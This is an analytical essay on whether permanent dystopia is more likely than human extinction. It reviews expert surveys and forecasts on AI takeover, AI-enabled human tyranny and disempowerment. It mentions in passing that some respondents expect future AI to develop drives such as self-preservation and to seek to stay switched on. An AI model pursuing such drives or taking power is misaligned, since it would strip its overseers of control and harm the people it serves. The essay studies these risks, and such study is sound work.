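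A society could create a permanently bad future by being mistaken about what makes life good. Such a mistake matters less today, because health, money and education help people on almost any view of well-being. But a society that could design new kinds of minds would have to choose between those views. It might fill the universe with "happiness machines" that feel constant bliss but have no friendships, knowledge or freedom, which would be superb if only happiness matters but could be nearly worthless if the other things matter too. Or it might fill the universe with achievement and friendship when only happiness matters, and so waste resources that could have produced far more of it. If people built either mistake into institutions as stable as those that Finnveden and colleagues describe, later generations might never be able to correct it.

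A worse possibility is that society depends on beings whose suffering nobody counts. Digital minds could greatly outnumber humans, and their owners might treat them like any other software. Suppose 100 billion people each have a life worth +10 on some scale, and a trillion digital workers each have a life worth −2. The total is −1 trillion, so this world is worse than an empty one, even though every voter is content. Animal farming is the obvious precedent. Moorhouse and MacAskill think the suffering of farmed animals may cancel out most or all of the improvement in human lives over recent centuries. In an EA Forum debate, Tremlett's *Discussion Thread* (2025), Charlie Harrison concludes that the future could be really bad if we treat digital minds as we now treat livestock.

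Giving digital minds full rights could also go wrong. If they could vote and multiplied faster than humans, they would soon win every election. Anyone who thinks human values have special importance might regard that future as an almost total loss.

The division of space could be another lasting mistake, if the first owners of each star system can hold it indefinitely. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that a race to claim the stars might leave a few people owning nearly everything. If everyone gets an equal share but can't easily trade it, much of space might go to people who have no use for it. Any division will look catastrophic to somebody, since some environmentalists would want to leave most of space untouched and other people would see that as a terrible waste.

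Uncounted suffering is the strongest of these examples of a dystopia without a tyrant, because it could make the future worse than extinction on almost any view that gives weight to suffering. The others are much more debatable, because whether they are catastrophes at all depends on which moral view is correct, and many of the people who hold the "wrong" view would be very happy.

### Surviving and flourishing

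Moorhouse and MacAskill's essay supports a larger argument that MacAskill makes in Forethought's *Better Futures*. He divides the expected value of the future into two parts. *Surviving* is the probability of avoiding a future of near-zero value this century. *Flourishing* is how good the future would be on average if we avoid that, as a share of the best we could feasibly achieve. The expected value is

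Surviving × Flourishing

MacAskill says he roughly puts Surviving above 80% and Flourishing below 10%. If we take exactly 80% and 10%, the future is worth 8% of the best feasible one. Removing all the risk of catastrophe would raise this to 10%. Raising Flourishing from 10% to 12.5% would have the same effect, and Flourishing has far more room to rise.

A world tyranny could count as a failure of Surviving even if billions of people were alive, because Surviving is defined in terms of value. So the 20% chance of failure implied by MacAskill's figure is not his probability of extinction.

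MacAskill's low estimate for Flourishing depends on the claim that only a narrow range of possible futures would be great. He and Moorhouse define the best feasible future as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. A near-best future, or "eutopia", has at least 90% of that value, and a mostly-great one has at least 50%. They argue that if we don't aim for the best, few of the futures we could reach would be even mostly great.

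Their reasoning is that a future has to get many things right at once, so its value may be more like a product than a sum. Suppose there are ten important factors, such as the treatment of digital minds and the use of space, and a civilisation scores 80% on each. If we average the scores, the future is worth 80% of the best. If we multiply them, it is worth

0.8¹⁰ = 0.11

or 11%. To reach 50%, it would have to score about 93% on every factor.

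The number of factors matters just as much. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures*, a forum post, points out that with hundreds of factors, the average future might be worth only 10⁻²⁰ of a near-best one. Multiplying 200 factors of 80% each does give about 4 × 10⁻²⁰. Because adding factors can change the conclusion this much, it is not very secure.

Multiplying averages in this way also assumes that the factors are independent, but a civilisation that reasoned well about ethics would probably do well on most of them. Suppose a civilisation has an even chance of scoring 100% on all ten factors or 60% on all ten. The average score on each factor is still 80%, but the average value of the future is about 50% instead of 11%. The estimate therefore depends heavily on whether future people would tend to get most things right together.

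### Would people aim for the best?

Few possible futures may be great, but a great one could still be likely if people tried to reach it. Very few arrangements of metal can fly, but aeroplanes are common because engineers set out to build them. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Moorhouse and MacAskill consider whether people might aim at a great future in the same way.

The most optimistic view is that almost everyone with power would eventually discover what is truly good and want to bring it about. People already agree about much, and attitudes to slavery and women have improved over the last few centuries. Superintelligent advisers could help settle factual disputes and expose bad reasoning. A surprising number of people who read drafts of the essay thought that even a global dictator might work out what was best and do it.

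Moorhouse and MacAskill aren't convinced. People agree about health and wealth partly because these are useful for almost any purpose, and that agreement could disappear once everyone has plenty. People also adopt their neighbours' values under pressure. In 1890, after the American government pressed the Mormon Church to end polygamy, the church's president announced a divine revelation against the practice. And very few people have reflected on ethics for long. Their views could diverge if they did, just as two walkers who start together and go in any direction will still be close after ten metres but could be very far apart after 100 miles.

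Past moral progress may also be a poor guide to the future. Oppressed groups won many of their rights through protests, strikes and persuasion, but animals such as chickens can't do any of these. Digital minds might never complain about servitude if their designers made them enjoy it. People could also ignore moral advice, even if it were perfect.

Moorhouse and MacAskill put more hope in trade. Suppose people who understand what is valuable own only 5% of the world's wealth. Most other people might care mainly about life near home and sell their claims to distant galaxies cheaply. If the first group could buy half of everything within reach, the future might be mostly great without wider moral agreement. But this requires secure property rights, and some people who understand what is valuable must still have something to trade. Moorhouse and MacAskill also warn that a group could extort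 others by threatening to create enormous suffering, which might cancel the gains from trade or make the future worse than it would have been without trade.

These arguments have changed MacAskill's mind. In his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*, he put the expected value of a surviving future at less than 1% of what it might be. He later moved closer to 10%, then settled on 5–10%. His estimate rose at least fivefold because he thought harder about the same question, so it may change again.

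### MacAskill's comparison of 1% and 50%

In a comment on Hutchinson's post in May 2026, MacAskill gave a less than 1% chance that an event by 2100 "prevents Earth-originating life from ever spreading to the stars" and a more than 50% chance that one "meaningfully affects the long-term value of Earth-originating civilisation". These figures don't compare extinction with dystopia, though a reader could easily think they do.

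The first figure is so low because MacAskill expects AI to settle space in essentially all worlds where it disempowers humanity. He thinks that if a pandemic killed everyone, another species capable of advanced technology would probably evolve while the Earth was still habitable. One commenter asks whether he has accounted for mirror life, which might also kill many of the animals and plants from which such a species could evolve.

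Several imaginary events show how little the two figures match the outcomes in question.

| Event before 2100 | Stops life from ever reaching the stars? | Affects long-term value? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills everyone and settles the galaxy | No | Yes | Human extinction |
| A pandemic kills everyone, and another species later builds spacecraft | No | Probably | Human extinction |
| A world tyranny bans space travel forever | Yes | Yes | Dystopia |
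| A fair treaty on space greatly improves the future | No | Yes | Neither |

MacAskill's 1% limit excludes most of the ways AI could cause human extinction, but it includes a tyranny that never leaves the Earth. He thinks humans might have an 80% chance of surviving past 2100 if AI disempowers them. If the chance of disempowerment were 10%, the chance of human extinction from AI alone would be 2%, twice his limit.

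The 50% includes changes for the better as well as the worse. It also includes nearly everything in the 1%, so the two outcomes aren't mutually exclusive. MacAskill adds that he would give a lower figure for events whose effects we could predict, because we know so little about the distant future, but not low enough to change his conclusion. He is comparing what might be worth working on, so it makes sense to count any large effect on the future.

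The same problem came up in Tremlett's March 2025 debate. The organisers defined "our extinction" as the end of all intelligent life that originated on Earth. William Kiely objected that under this definition AI could kill every human without causing extinction, and said he had ignored the definition when he voted. Tremlett suggested counting an AI takeover as extinction only if the AI lacked consciousness or moral value. Another participant replied that people who disagreed about moral value would then disagree about whether extinction had happened.

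### How low can the bar be?

We can't work out how many surviving futures are dystopias from their average value of 5–10%. Every future might be worth 7% of the best, or 7% of them might be perfect and the rest worthless. Both cases average 7%, but in the second, 93% of surviving futures are dystopias on almost any definition.

The table uses an invented distribution between these extremes. Out of 1,000 equally likely futures, humanity dies out in 30 and survives in the other 970. Those 970 are worth, on average, about 7% as much as the best future, in line with MacAskill's estimate. Each row shows the result of counting everything in that row and the rows above it as a dystopia.

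| Value compared with the best feasible future | Futures in this range | Typical value | Total dystopias | Dystopia share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worse than nothing | 20 | −10% | 20 | 0.40 |
| 0–0.1% | 60 | 0.05% | 80 | 0.73 |
| 0.1–1% | 340 | 0.5% | 420 | 0.93 |
| 1–10% | 400 | 4% | 820 | 0.96 |
| 10–50% | 120 | 25% | 940 | 0.97 |
| Above 50% | 30 | 80% | Not counted | Not counted |

Extinction is more likely than dystopia if a dystopia has to be worse than nothing, but dystopia is 27 times as likely as extinction if it includes any future worth less than 10% of the best. Greaves's stricter definition, which requires a loss of 90% of the value we should now expect, would set the threshold at about 0.7% of the best. Dystopia would probably still be much more likely than extinction, but this depends heavily on how many futures fall just below that threshold.

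The table assumes that events before 2100 settle how good each future will be. If they settled only half of the futures in each range, the dystopia share with a 10% bar would still be 0.93.

With the 10% bar, the comparison depends little on how dangerous the world is. If the chance of extinction were 30% instead of 3% and the surviving futures kept the same proportions, dystopia's share would still be 0.66. With the "worse than nothing" bar, that share would fall from 0.40 to about 0.05. Someone who uses the 10% bar can therefore argue that dystopia is more likely than extinction without knowing much about pandemics, AI takeover or dictators, as long as they believe that humanity will probably survive and that the best futures are rare.

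For the same reason, the claim becomes much less informative. Most people who hear that a dystopia is more likely than extinction will imagine oppression or misery, but the 10% bar could include common-sense utopia. In *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, a commenter warns against imagining futures with a tiny fraction of the best value as barren or neutral. Such futures could be far better than today's world, and the joy in them would be real.

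Moorhouse and MacAskill's way of measuring value shows how demanding this standard is. They call eutopia more than twice as good as another future if a 50% chance of eutopia and a 50% chance of near-term extinction is better than a guarantee of the other future. By the same reasoning, someone who thinks common-sense utopia is worth less than 10% of the best feasible future should prefer a 10% chance of the best future and a 90% chance of near-term extinction to a guarantee of common-sense utopia. Anyone who would refuse that gamble on moral grounds doesn't think common-sense utopia is worth so little, and shouldn't count it as a dystopia.

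## What have surveys of researchers asked and found?

Most surveys have asked researchers about extinction alone, or about one combined outcome that covers both extinction and a loss of human control. To learn whether researchers think permanent dystopia is more likely than extinction, we would need a survey in which the same researchers gave a separate probability for each outcome by the same date.

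### The summit survey of February 2026

The Summit on Existential Security is a small gathering of people who lead work on existential risk and AI safety. Its organisers surveyed attendees before the 2026 event, and 59 agreed to make their answers public. The organisers asked for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". The median answer was 25% and the mean was 34%. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%, and nine people gave at least 70%.

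These figures don't show which outcome the attendees thought was more likely. Suppose two of them answered 25%. One might have meant a 20% chance of extinction and a 5% chance that people survive under AI rule, and the other might have meant the reverse. If AI rule counts as a dystopia, the dystopia share is 0.20 for the first person and 0.80 for the second.

A few attendees explained their answers. One put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which might not make the future bad. Another thought full extinction would be fairly hard to cause. A third wouldn't call it disempowerment if humanity's considered preferences still had a major influence on the future, even if no present-day humans were around. The first two comments suggest that survival is the more likely outcome, but these attendees chose to comment, and nobody knows how the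 others would have divided their answers.

It is also unclear whether the question covers human tyranny. Under a world dictator, one human still controls the future, but almost everyone else has lost control of it. Some attendees may have counted this as human disempowerment, while others may have thought only of humans losing control to machines. If most read the question the second way, the 25% leaves out the only dystopias in the narrow count.

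### Why a wish for more work is not a probability

The organisers also asked whether people working on existential risk should put more or less of their resources into various problems, on a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). AI-enabled human takeover had the clearest support, averaging +0.78, and 43 of the 59 wanted more or much more work on it. Improving the futures in which humanity survives averaged +0.51. Misaligned AI takeover averaged −0.14, mostly because attendees who expected AGI after 2032 wanted less work on it.

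MacAskill ran a smaller survey at the same summit and described it in a comment on Hutchinson's post. He asked people to imagine they could assign a highly capable person to any of nine areas, and to rank the areas by priority. AI-enabled concentration of human power came first, misaligned power-seeking AI second and biological risk fifth. Only 16 people took part, and MacAskill warned that the respondents were probably not typical of the attendees.

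Neither result necessarily means that specialists now think human tyranny is likelier than AI takeover, because someone choosing what to work on also has to consider how bad each outcome would be, how much difference more work could make, and how many people are already doing it. MacAskill estimates that AI safety still gets 10 to 100 times as much money and labour as work on the concentration of human power.

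Suppose, for example, that AI takeover has a 10% chance and 50 teams working on it, while human takeover has a 3% chance and one team. Suppose also that each doubling of the number of teams working on a risk reduces that risk by a tenth. A new team would lower the chance of human takeover by 0.3 percentage points, but the chance of AI takeover by only about 0.03 points. If both outcomes are equally bad, the team would do about ten times as much good by working on human takeover, even though AI takeover is more than three times as likely.

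The attendees may also have meant different things by "more resources". Some may have been dividing a fixed budget, where more for one problem means less for another. Others may have wanted the whole field to grow, so they could have asked for more work on every problem.

### Earlier surveys of specialists

In 2008, participants at a conference on global catastrophic risks in Oxford filled in an informal survey. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 19%, and their median for extinction caused by superintelligent AI was 5%. They estimated how many people various disasters would kill, so their answers did not cover a permanent tyranny that killed few people.

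A survey from August 2020 comes closest to comparing dystopia with extinction. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett wrote to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, and 75 (56%) replied (*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, 2021). They asked the researchers to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, and to say how likely each of five scenarios was to have been the cause.

| Scenario | What goes wrong | Outcomes it could include |
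|---|---|---|
| "Superintelligence" | A single hostile AI quickly takes over the world, and the future contains very little that we value | Extinction, or survivors under AI rule |
| Influence-seeking AIs | Training accidentally produces many AIs that seek influence, and they eventually fail catastrophically | Extinction, or survivors with no influence |
| Easily measured goals | AIs pursue what is easy to measure instead of what people care about, and humans permanently lose some influence | Survivors in a much worse future |
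| War | AI makes a war between humans so much worse that it causes an existential catastrophe | Extinction, collapse or a permanent tyranny |
| Misuse | Somebody deliberately uses AI in a way that causes an existential catastrophe | Extinction, collapse or a permanent tyranny |

The median probability was between 10% and 12.5% for each scenario, and 20% for everything else. The means were a little higher, at 15–18% for each scenario and 25% for everything else. But the researchers disagreed a lot. For every scenario, at least one researcher gave a probability of 70% or more, while 64% of respondents gave at least three of the scenarios no more than 10% each. The researchers also weren't confident in their answers, with a median confidence of 2 on a scale from 0 (a random guess) to 6 (complete certainty).

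We can use these answers to put rough limits on dystopia's share of the risk. Suppose each of the five scenarios accounts for 15% of the risk and other scenarios account for the remaining 25%. Only the scenario about easily measured goals clearly leaves people alive. On the wide count, dystopia's share could therefore be as low as 15%, if all the other scenarios ended in extinction, or as high as 100%, if none of them did.

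Greenblatt's estimate that a quarter of AI takeovers would kill everyone narrows this range a little. If it applies to both the hostile superintelligence and the influence-seeking AIs, 7.5 of their combined 30 percentage points are extinction and 22.5 are dystopia. Adding the 15 points for easily measured goals brings dystopia to 37.5. The remaining 55 points, for war, misuse and other scenarios, could be either, so dystopia's share is between 0.375 and 0.925. On the narrow count, we would also need to know how often misuse or war led to tyranny, which respondents weren't asked.

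Rob Bensinger of MIRI sent out another survey in May 2021. He reached about 117 people working on long-term risks from AI, and 44 replied (38%). He asked how likely it was that the overall value of the future would be "drastically less than it could have been" for either of two reasons:

- Humanity does too little technical research on AI safety. The median answer was 20% and the mean about 30%.
- AI systems don't do what the people deploying them intended. The median was 30% and the mean about 40%.

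Bensinger's wording covers extinction, dystopia, and perhaps some quite pleasant futures. One respondent pointed out that "drastically less" could describe either a destroyed world or a future much better than the present that might have been better still. The respondent tried to give an answer between the two readings, and said the probability would be lower for the destroyed world alone. Each of the 44 respondents had to decide individually which futures to count, which is the same problem as deciding whether common-sense utopia is a dystopia.

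Bensinger, who works in the field, had once predicted that at least 80% of AI safety researchers at five leading organisations would see more than a 10% chance of losing most of the future's value through failures in technical AI safety. Of the 19 respondents who said they did technical or strategy research at those organisations, only 11 (58%) gave an answer above 10% to his roughly equivalent first question.

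The two surveys also produced surprisingly different totals. Clarke and his co-authors asked for the overall probability of an existential catastrophe due to AI, including through misuse, and the median answer was 10%. Bensinger asked about AI systems not doing what people intended, which leaves out most misuse, yet his median was 30%. Five of the 27 people who gave Bensinger an affiliation worked at MIRI, compared with one in 43 in the earlier survey. Bensinger also let people write any number, whereas the earlier form listed 14 options below 10% and only two above 90%, which may have made low answers seem more normal.

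### What AI researchers say

The largest surveys come from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, whose *FAQ* lists editions from 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. They survey researchers who have published at leading AI conferences, and most of these researchers don't specialise in existential risk.

In the early editions, researchers divided 100% between possible long-run effects of advanced AI, from extremely good to extremely bad. Human extinction was given as an example of an extremely bad effect, but a permanent tyranny would also have counted. In 2022, AI Impacts added two questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" to check whether people were using the category for lesser disasters. The medians were 5% and 10%. AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* suggests that many people who chose "extremely bad" were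 therefore thinking of something on the scale of extinction.

AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) ran from June to August and had 738 respondents, a response rate of 17%. Its two questions about extinction still combined it with disempowerment. Some respondents gave the probability that future AI advances in general would cause either outcome, and their median was 5%. Others gave the probability that "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" would cause either outcome, and their median was 10%. This result is strange because the narrower cause received the higher probability.

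Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause a disaster, so the probability of a disaster from loss of control can't be higher than the probability of one from AI advances in general. Both questions asked about the same outcome, as one reader pointed out and the full wording in AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* shows. Grace (2022), who leads the surveys, described the 10% as the chance of "x-risk" and the 5% as the chance of extinction, which makes it look as though the 10% question covered a broader outcome.

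Grace's explanation is that different people answered the two questions and that the true median is close to the divide between 5% and 10%. Because many people give round numbers, one person's answer can then be enough to double the median. Suppose each group has 101 people who all answer either 5% or 10%. If 51 people in the first group and 50 in the second choose 5%, the medians are 5% and 10%.

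The 2023 edition had 2,778 respondents, about 15% of those invited. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) describe it as the largest survey of its kind in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. On the question about AI advances in general, which 1,321 respondents answered, the median was again 5% and the mean was 16.2% (*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 2026). In the peer-reviewed version of *Thousands of AI Authors*, Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart report that between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, depending on the question's wording.

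Researchers answered the fourth edition in December 2024, and the results appeared in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 email addresses and received 2,052 responses, or 10%. It analysed 1,580 of them after removing those from people it had invited by mistake. The median for extinction or similarly severe disempowerment had doubled from 5% to 10%, but the mean had risen only from 16.2% to 18.3%. A small change in people's answers can move the median that far, so the mean is probably a better guide, and it suggests that opinion moved only slightly.

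AI Impacts also combined the 1,489 responses to three versions of the question. The mean was 18.2%. Portfolio reports that 51% of these researchers gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. None of them had to say how much of their figure was for extinction.

Other groups have copied this combined wording. Before a public event at Harvard, organisers asked the audience a slightly altered version of the question, and the median answer was in the 40–60% range. Svenska Dagbladet, a Swedish newspaper, asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk that advanced AI would cause extinction, or a comparable permanent loss of human control over the future, before 2050. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that three mathematics professors at Chalmers University in Gothenburg gave 60–80%. Others thought the risk was low, and some thought too little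 was known to estimate it. Because all these results are for the combined risk, they don't show which part of it is larger.

### Concern about authoritarian control

AI Impacts asked separately about authoritarian rule, but it asked about concern instead of probability. Respondents rated how much concern each of several possible developments over the next thirty years deserved. In the latest edition, between 69% and 72% thought that authoritarian regimes using AI to control their populations deserved substantial or extreme concern. Portfolio gives the same range for growing inequality and for dangerous groups obtaining powerful tools such as engineered viruses. Only 46% said the same about a powerful AI with badly chosen goals.

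Authoritarian governments already use technology to control people, so a researcher can be extremely concerned about this without expecting any regime to rule the whole world or last forever. That AI researchers apparently worry more about tyranny than about the main route to extinction by AI therefore doesn't necessarily mean they think a permanent dystopia is more likely. Even more of them, 83%, were worried about the false information AI could spread, but hardly anyone would conclude that false information is the most likely cause of an existential catastrophe.

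Answers also depend on whether a survey mentions extreme risks. Portfolio describes a separate study in which more than 4,000 AI researchers could name any concern they liked, and only 3% named existential risk as their main one. This is compatible with AI Impacts' results, because someone can give extinction or disempowerment a 10% chance and still worry more about something happening now.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports on a Delphi study run in late 2025, in which 272 experts from around the world rated 24 risks over three rounds and could revise their ratings after seeing how others responded. The experts placed the centralisation of power among the five risks likely to cause the most severe harm within five years, along with dangerous AI capabilities, competitive pressures, weapons and cyberattacks, and false information.

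The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if the world carried on as usual. In this study, a catastrophe could mean a million deaths or just $100 billion in financial losses, which is less than 0.1% of the world's annual economic output. A ruler could easily cause that much damage without gaining permanent power, so we can't infer from this result how likely the experts thought an unrecoverable dystopia was.

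### The forecasting tournament of 2022

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament tested whether people who disagreed about these risks would disagree less if they had time and a reason to persuade one another. It ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. There were 80 experts, mostly on particular risks such as AI or nuclear war, and 89 superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate short-range forecasts.

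The participants first made forecasts alone. They then discussed them in teams of only experts or only superforecasters, and later in mixed teams. They explained their reasoning in writing, and the organisers offered prizes for good forecasts and persuasive explanations.

| Outcome by 2100 | Experts' median | Superforecasters' median |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10% of humanity dies within five years | 20% | 9% |
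| Human extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |

After months of discussion, the experts still thought extinction was six times as likely as the superforecasters did, and extinction caused by AI about eight times as likely. Few people changed their forecasts much. Forecasts differed far more between individuals than between the two groups. For extinction caused by AI, the middle 90% of forecasts ran from about one in a million to 37%, even without the seven people who put it at exactly zero.

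The tournament separated extinction from other disasters more clearly than the AI Impacts surveys did, but it used a slightly unusual definition of extinction, which was the world's population falling below 5,000. If an AI kept the last 4,000 people in a permanent zoo, this would count as extinction, although "dystopia" describes it better. A tyranny ruling eight billion people would count as neither extinction nor mass death, however long it lasted.

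The tournament's organisers asked about extinction but not dystopia, so we don't know which the participants thought was more likely. Someone who accepts the experts' median forecast for extinction should think dystopia is more likely if its probability exceeds 6%. For someone who accepts the superforecasters' median, the threshold is 1%.

### Forecasts of mass death and authoritarian rule

The tournament's organisers now also run a regular panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. The panel's survey of May and June 2026 covered both mass death and authoritarian government, so it is tempting to use it to compare extinction with dystopia. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's probability that AI will cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of humanity within five years:

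| Date | If AI progresses slowly | If AI progresses rapidly |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 10% |

If AI progresses rapidly, the median expert gives a 15% chance that AI or something else will kill more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period by 2100. Most such disasters would leave billions alive. Since any event that killed everyone within five years would also count, 15% is a rough upper limit on the chance of sudden extinction. It is not a limit on the chance of slower extinction, in which the population shrinks over a century.

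The question about authoritarian government concerned the world's ten largest economies, two of which, China and Russia, already count as authoritarian on the index the survey used. Assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert gives about a 25% chance that at least four of the ten will be authoritarian by 2040, and a 5% chance that at least five will be.

The fact that this 25% is higher than the 15% for mass death doesn't show that dystopia is more likely. Even if four of the ten largest economies were authoritarian, the other six would not be, and all four regimes might fall within a generation. Nor is the 25% an upper limit on the chance of dystopia, as the 15% is for sudden extinction, because a permanent tyranny could begin at any time between 2040 and 2100.

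### Where dystopia is missing altogether

People who collect or publish probabilities have often left dystopia out. Aird's 2020 database has categories for causes such as AI and nuclear war, but none for dystopia. In a 2015 report on twelve risks that threaten civilisation, Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong gave probabilities for several of them, including AI and nuclear war, but declined to give one for bad global governance, the risk on their list closest to a permanent world tyranny.

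The probability of a permanent dystopia is harder to estimate than that of extinction. For extinction, a forecaster can often start with the chance of a nuclear war and then ask how many people it would kill. For a world tyranny, the forecaster has to judge whether anyone could establish it, how bad it would be and whether it would last forever. Declining to guess may be sensible, but a list of published probabilities can then make extinction look like the main danger simply because more people have estimated it.

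A vote on the EA Forum during its Existential Choices Debate Week in March 2025 did compare extinction with bad futures. Participants placed themselves on a scale according to whether they thought it better, at the margin, to reduce the chance of extinction or to increase the value of the futures in which we survive. Like the summit's questions about resources, this question is about what to work on. Someone who believes that a bad future with survivors is much more likely than extinction could still vote for reducing the chance of extinction because it seems easier to prevent. The votes are also hard to interpret because, as Kiely's objection showed, participants didn't all use the official definition of extinction.

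None of the surveys in the table below asked the same people for the probabilities of both human extinction and an unrecoverable dystopia. The response rate is in brackets where there is one.

| Survey | Respondents | What they judged | Main result | Does it separate dystopia from extinction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford conference, 2008 | Conference participants | Human extinction by 2100 | Median 19% | Extinction only |
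| Clarke and colleagues, August 2020 | 75 researchers (56%) | Which scenario was responsible, if AI causes an existential catastrophe | Medians of 10–12.5% for each of five scenarios, 20% for others | Partly, but most scenarios could include both |
| Bensinger, May 2021 | 44 researchers (38%) | A future worth drastically less because of AI | Medians 20% and 30% | No |
| AI Impacts, June–August 2022 | 738 AI researchers (17%) | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | Medians 5% and 10% | No |
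| Persuasion tournament, June–October 2022 | 80 experts and 89 superforecasters | Human extinction by 2100 | Medians 6% and 1% | Extinction only |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 2,778 AI researchers (15%) | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | Median 5%, mean 16.2% | No |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | 1,580 AI researchers after screening (10%) | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | Median 10%, mean 18.3% | No |
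| Existential Choices Debate Week, March 2025 | EA Forum users | Whether to prevent extinction or improve futures with survivors | A vote on priorities | Yes, but without probabilities |
| Delphi study, late 2025 | 272 AI experts | 24 risks over five years | Centralisation of power among the five most severe | No question on either |
| Summit on Existential Security, February 2026 | 59 attendees | Extinction or permanent human disempowerment by 2100 | Median 25%, mean 34% | No |
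| MacAskill's survey, February 2026 | 16 summit attendees | Priority of nine areas of work | Concentration of human power first, misaligned AI second | Ranks causes, not outcomes |
| Forecasting Research Institute, May–June 2026 | AI experts, superforecasters and the public | Mass death by 2100 and authoritarian government by 2040 | If AI progress is rapid, experts' medians are 15% for mass death from any cause and about 25% for four or more authoritarian states | Separate questions, but on milder outcomes |

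## Is there a consensus, and how much is it worth as evidence?

Researchers who study existential risk mostly agree that the danger is large enough to deserve serious work, but there is no good evidence that they agree on whether extinction is more likely than a permanent dystopia. Believing that dystopia is more likely therefore doesn't contradict any documented consensus, although many specialists might disagree if asked.

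### What researchers agree on

In May 2023, many well-known AI scientists signed a statement that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". They agreed that extinction is possible and worth preventing, but the statement included no probability. Someone who thought permanent tyranny was more likely than extinction could also have signed it.

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, describes a survey of 111 people with experience in machine learning ("P(doom)" means someone's probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI). Of the respondents, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. These figures add up to 120%, so at least 20% agreed with both statements. Someone can think a risk is fairly small and still want researchers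 to take it seriously.

Field found two clusters of opinion. Some respondents saw future AI as a tool that people could turn off if it misbehaved, while others expected it to develop drives of its own, such as self-preservation. The second group has more reason to fear an AI takeover, but someone in the first might still worry about a dictator using the tool. Respondents rated nine statements, none of them about human rulers, so we can't tell how many had that worry.

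Lists of individual estimates can also make agreement about extinction look stronger than it is. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) introduces its list with a survey's figure for "extinction risk", and the estimates include Roman Yampolskiy's 99.9% and Christiano's 46%. It warns that people mean different things by "doom". Christiano's 46%, for example, includes disasters that most people survive, and extinction accounts for at most 20 percentage points of it.

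The few people whose published figures allow a comparison don't agree either. Christiano's and Greenblatt's estimates imply that dystopia is more likely than extinction on the wide count, while MIRI's imply that extinction is far more likely.

### Who joins the field, and who answers

People who think a risk is high are more likely to spend their careers on it. Suppose 1,000 people look into existential risk, and half conclude that it is 2% and half that it is 20%. If 5% of the first group and 50% of the second join the field, it will have 25 people who say 2% and 250 who say 20%. The average estimate in the field will be 18.4%, but the average among all 1,000 people was 11%.

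Learning more about AI safety may also make people more worried. Field found that the least concerned respondents knew least about it. Of all respondents, 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. This is the idea that AIs with very different goals would seek some of the same things, such as staying switched on. But people who are already worried also have more reason to read about safety, and a single survey can't show which came first. Only about ten respondents were safety researchers, and most came from one fellowship programme.

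Critics of the 2026 Summit on Existential Security said its guest list favoured one cluster of views within effective altruism and AI safety. One guessed that this cluster accounts for about 30% of thinking about existential risk. An organiser replied that the description was fair for an event focused on existential risk. Another critic answered that several other groups care about existential risk, including MIRI, campaigners for a pause in AI development, and academic machine learning researchers. An attendee thought that about half of the groups named were decently represented.

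It isn't clear whether this kind of selection favours extinction or dystopia. If people close to MIRI are missing, the remaining attendees may be less likely to expect extinction. But people who mainly fear tyranny can work on human rights, election law or press freedom, and may never think of themselves as existential risk researchers, while people who mainly fear extinction have fewer other fields to work in.

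AI Impacts avoids much of this problem by surveying AI researchers in general, but only about 15% of those it invited in 2023 responded. The respondents' mean estimate of the probability of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was 16.2%. We don't know what the other 85% would have said, but if their mean had been 5%, the mean for everyone invited would have been 6.7%.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher who ignored her invitation to take part in the survey. She suspects that such surveys attract junior people and those keen to be heard. Katja Grace's team at AI Impacts tried to make the 2023 sample more representative by inviting more people from more conferences, but Mitchell objects that it still left out the main conferences on AI ethics. Participants in those conferences might have thought more than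 most about the oppressive uses of AI, so their absence could matter for a comparison between dystopia and extinction.

### How much the wording matters

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the AI Impacts questions and declined to take part. He told Scientific American that many of them were written from the perspective of an "AI-doomer". For some questions, respondents had to assume that people would eventually build a machine able to outperform humans at every task, which not every researcher accepts. He also doubted that most respondents were doing a careful risk analysis, since nobody asked them to justify their numbers. Tim van Erven, who did take part, later regretted it because the questions didn't specify how AI would cause extinction.

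Grace replied that it is important to know whether AI researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that at least one survey should ask them. Some critics suspected bias because AI Impacts had received money from funders linked to effective altruism. She answered that her colleagues' beliefs varied more than people thought, and that she had written one of the best pieces on the arguments against expecting AI to cause extinction.

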